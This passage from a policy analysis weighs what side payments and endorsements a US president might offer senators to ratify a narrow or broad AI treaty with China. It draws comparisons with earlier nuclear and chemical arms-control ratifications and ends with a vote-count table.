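A president could offer senators funding for military AI in return for their votes, as earlier presidents offered missiles and bombers. The offer would have the same weakness as those earlier ones, because senators could expect the money with or without a treaty, as with Jimmy Carter's MX missile. The Armed Services Committee already wants a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

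Secure computing looks like a better offer. It would mean making data centres and chips much harder to hack, so that a foreign government could not steal a model's weights. Senators who distrust China have reason to want this even without a treaty, but a treaty would make it more urgent because inspectors would visit the same buildings. Secure computing would reduce a risk that the treaty created, much as the safeguards of 1963 did.

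Money for chips and power stations would appeal to Coons and Cotton, whose resolution supports investment in AI infrastructure. But it could lose the votes of senators like Sanders, who want to slow AI development. A president who wants votes from both groups could also offer testing bodies and worker training, though every addition would give fiscal conservatives another reason to vote no. Paul, who tried to end funding for the Senate's arms control working group, would be unlikely to support a large new agency.

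Funding for the laboratories might be the most efficient side payment for a narrow agreement. They have secure computers and long experience with classified work, and their states have senators in both parties. Ben Ray Luján, who signed the letter, represents New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia. A programme there to develop ways of verifying AI agreements would help the treaty and bring money to his state. But Luján already favours an agreement, so the money would be better spent in other laboratory states whose senators are doubtful.

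### Whose endorsement would count

The Joint Chiefs would have to tell senators whether the treaty was militarily acceptable. They would probably want written assurance that a narrow agreement did not restrict weapons or expose military models to inspection. For a broad one, they would want an exemption or a large programme of their own. They might also ask for better testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

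Intelligence officials would matter more than they did for New START, because verification would be the treaty's weakest point and only they could tell senators how well the United States could monitor Chinese data centres. In return, they would want more analysts and sensors, and rules like those of 1997 to protect their sources. They could not honestly promise high confidence in their monitoring, so the administration would need to settle on a realistic standard before they testified.

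Scientific endorsements would be harder to get than in the nuclear debates because much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies a treaty would regulate. Van Hollen's group noted that testing AI models before release is still voluntary in the United States. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories could fill part of the gap if the government gave them the staff and computers to examine advanced models. As in 2010, they would then be endorsing a treaty that funded their own work.

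Companies could have great influence if they supported inspections, as chemical manufacturers did in 1997, but their interests differ. A developer might welcome a treaty that made Chinese competitors run the same tests. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each promised to stop or delay development in certain circumstances, and a treaty could reassure them that rivals would stop too. Chip makers would have less to gain, since a broad limit would shrink the market for their best products.

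The industry's recent lobbying is discouraging. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged Congress to drop Cotton's bill, arguing that even "creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology is harmful". Companies that object to tracking exported chips would presumably object more strongly to inspectors in their data centres. Roll Call notes that Anthropic did not join the campaign against the chip bills, so a president might find at least one large developer willing to testify for a treaty.

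Developers would probably ask for protection of their model weights and for freedom from conflicting state laws. Granting the second request could lose the vote of Cantwell, who is one of the senators most interested in an agreement with China. In 2025 she stopped an attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

For a narrow agreement, support from a hawkish senator such as Cotton or Roger Wicker might be more useful than any of these endorsements. Both sponsored S. Res. 490, so they would probably insist on chip controls and military AI first.

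### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Carter and Barack Obama could offer senators new missiles and submarines because the treaties limited how many weapons each country had but allowed it to replace old ones. A new submarine, for example, did not raise New START's ceiling on warheads. A president who bought votes for a broad AI treaty by funding data centres would make the treaty easier to break, because the same chips can train a model within the limit or far above it. At the 2025 price in the *Tentative Draft*, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, which could exceed the draft's training limit in roughly nine hours.

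The president could reduce the problem by putting the new chips under inspection or by funding things other than computing, but senators who want American dominance may not accept these substitutes.

An AI treaty would also differ from New START in covering privately owned technology, since New START covered missiles and bombers that belonged to governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it let inspectors into commercial plants, but it left chemical companies free to sell their main products. A broad AI treaty would restrict what the leading developers most want to build, so they and their investors would have a far stronger reason to fight it than chemical companies had to fight the convention.

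AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. New START's limit meant the same thing in 2026 as it had in 2011, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in a few years might be far more capable than one trained with the same number today, because methods will have improved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal. American inspectors also had decades of practice counting Russian missiles, whereas nobody has yet inspected a foreign data centre under a treaty to find out what its chips were doing.

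Henry Jackson asked for equality with the Soviet Union in 1972, but the sponsors of S. Res. 490 want more than equality with China. According to the resolution, American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. An equal limit on training would remove much of the benefit of that lead, so the sponsors could reject a treaty that met Jackson's standard.

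Supporters could reply that a limit adopted while the United States was ahead would preserve part of its advantage. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let people keep using today's safe AI applications, and American companies have the better models. That argument might win over some hawks, but Beijing would not welcome it if a president made it publicly.

The nuclear record is a better guide to how the Senate bargains, since an AI treaty would need the same two-thirds.

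### Would public alarm lower the price?

All of this assumes that senators' views stay roughly the same. If many of them came to see the lack of a treaty as dangerous, they would need less in return for voting yes. There are signs of growing concern. The Express Tribune reported in September that most Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, and Kennedy's bill shows that at least one conservative Republican is worried too. In 1963, fear of radioactive fallout helped create demand for the test ban.

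But public opinion alone has rarely been enough to get a treaty ratified. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though it was popular. Alarm about AI might lead senators to regulate American companies instead of making an agreement with China. Kennedy, for example, wanted a domestic law and did not propose a treaty.

An incident could sway senators more than a poll, but its effect would depend on whom they blamed. If an American company lost control of a model and caused serious damage, many senators might conclude that both countries needed limits. If they traced an attack to a Chinese model, they might want more chip controls and fewer talks, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification. Bessent has already warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

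Negotiators would need months to write a treaty and the Senate might need a year to consider it, by which time the alarm could have faded. A president who wanted to use a moment of alarm would need a treaty text and a way to verify compliance ready beforehand.

### What each treaty would cost

The next table compares the two treaties in the 56–44 Senate that meets in January 2027. The Democratic votes are assumptions, chosen to show how much the count could vary.

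| | Narrow agreement | Broad limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed Democratic yes votes | 52 of 56 | 40 of 56 |
| Republicans needed if all 100 vote | 15 of 44 | 27 of 44 |
| Most difficult conditions | Chip export controls | Weights, defence exemptions, thresholds, chip export controls |
| Most suitable payments | Testing bodies, secure computing, laboratory work | The same, plus help for companies and workers |
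| Main risk | Senators see it as worthless | No payment satisfies hawks without weakening the limit |

A president could probably meet the Senate's demands for a narrow agreement. The conditions would likely be mostly reports and assurances that China could ignore, and the payments could be small compared with the tens of billions in Obama's nuclear plan. The hardest part might be persuading senators that the agreement was worth having, since they could not easily tell whether China was reporting its incidents. The president could probably also bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, because the 1961 statute on reducing armaments does not seem to cover a promise to test models and share warnings. That would avoid the concessions needed to win the last votes, but a successor could drop the agreement more easily.

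A broad treaty would be hard to ratify because many doubtful senators want what it would forbid. Cotton, for example, wants faster American progress on AI, which nobody can offer him in exchange for a limit on it. Given senators' current positions, there may be no package of side payments that would win 67 votes, however much the President was willing to spend. A serious incident could change that, and so could reliable inspections that did not expose American models.

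A broad treaty would also need a domestic law to bind private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The House would have to pass that law, and Senate opponents could filibuster it, so the President would have to bargain for votes twice. He could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement, as Richard Nixon did with SALT I, and to pass the law along with it. That would normally take 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67. Under the assumptions in the table, he would need 20 Republicans instead of 27, plus a majority in the House.
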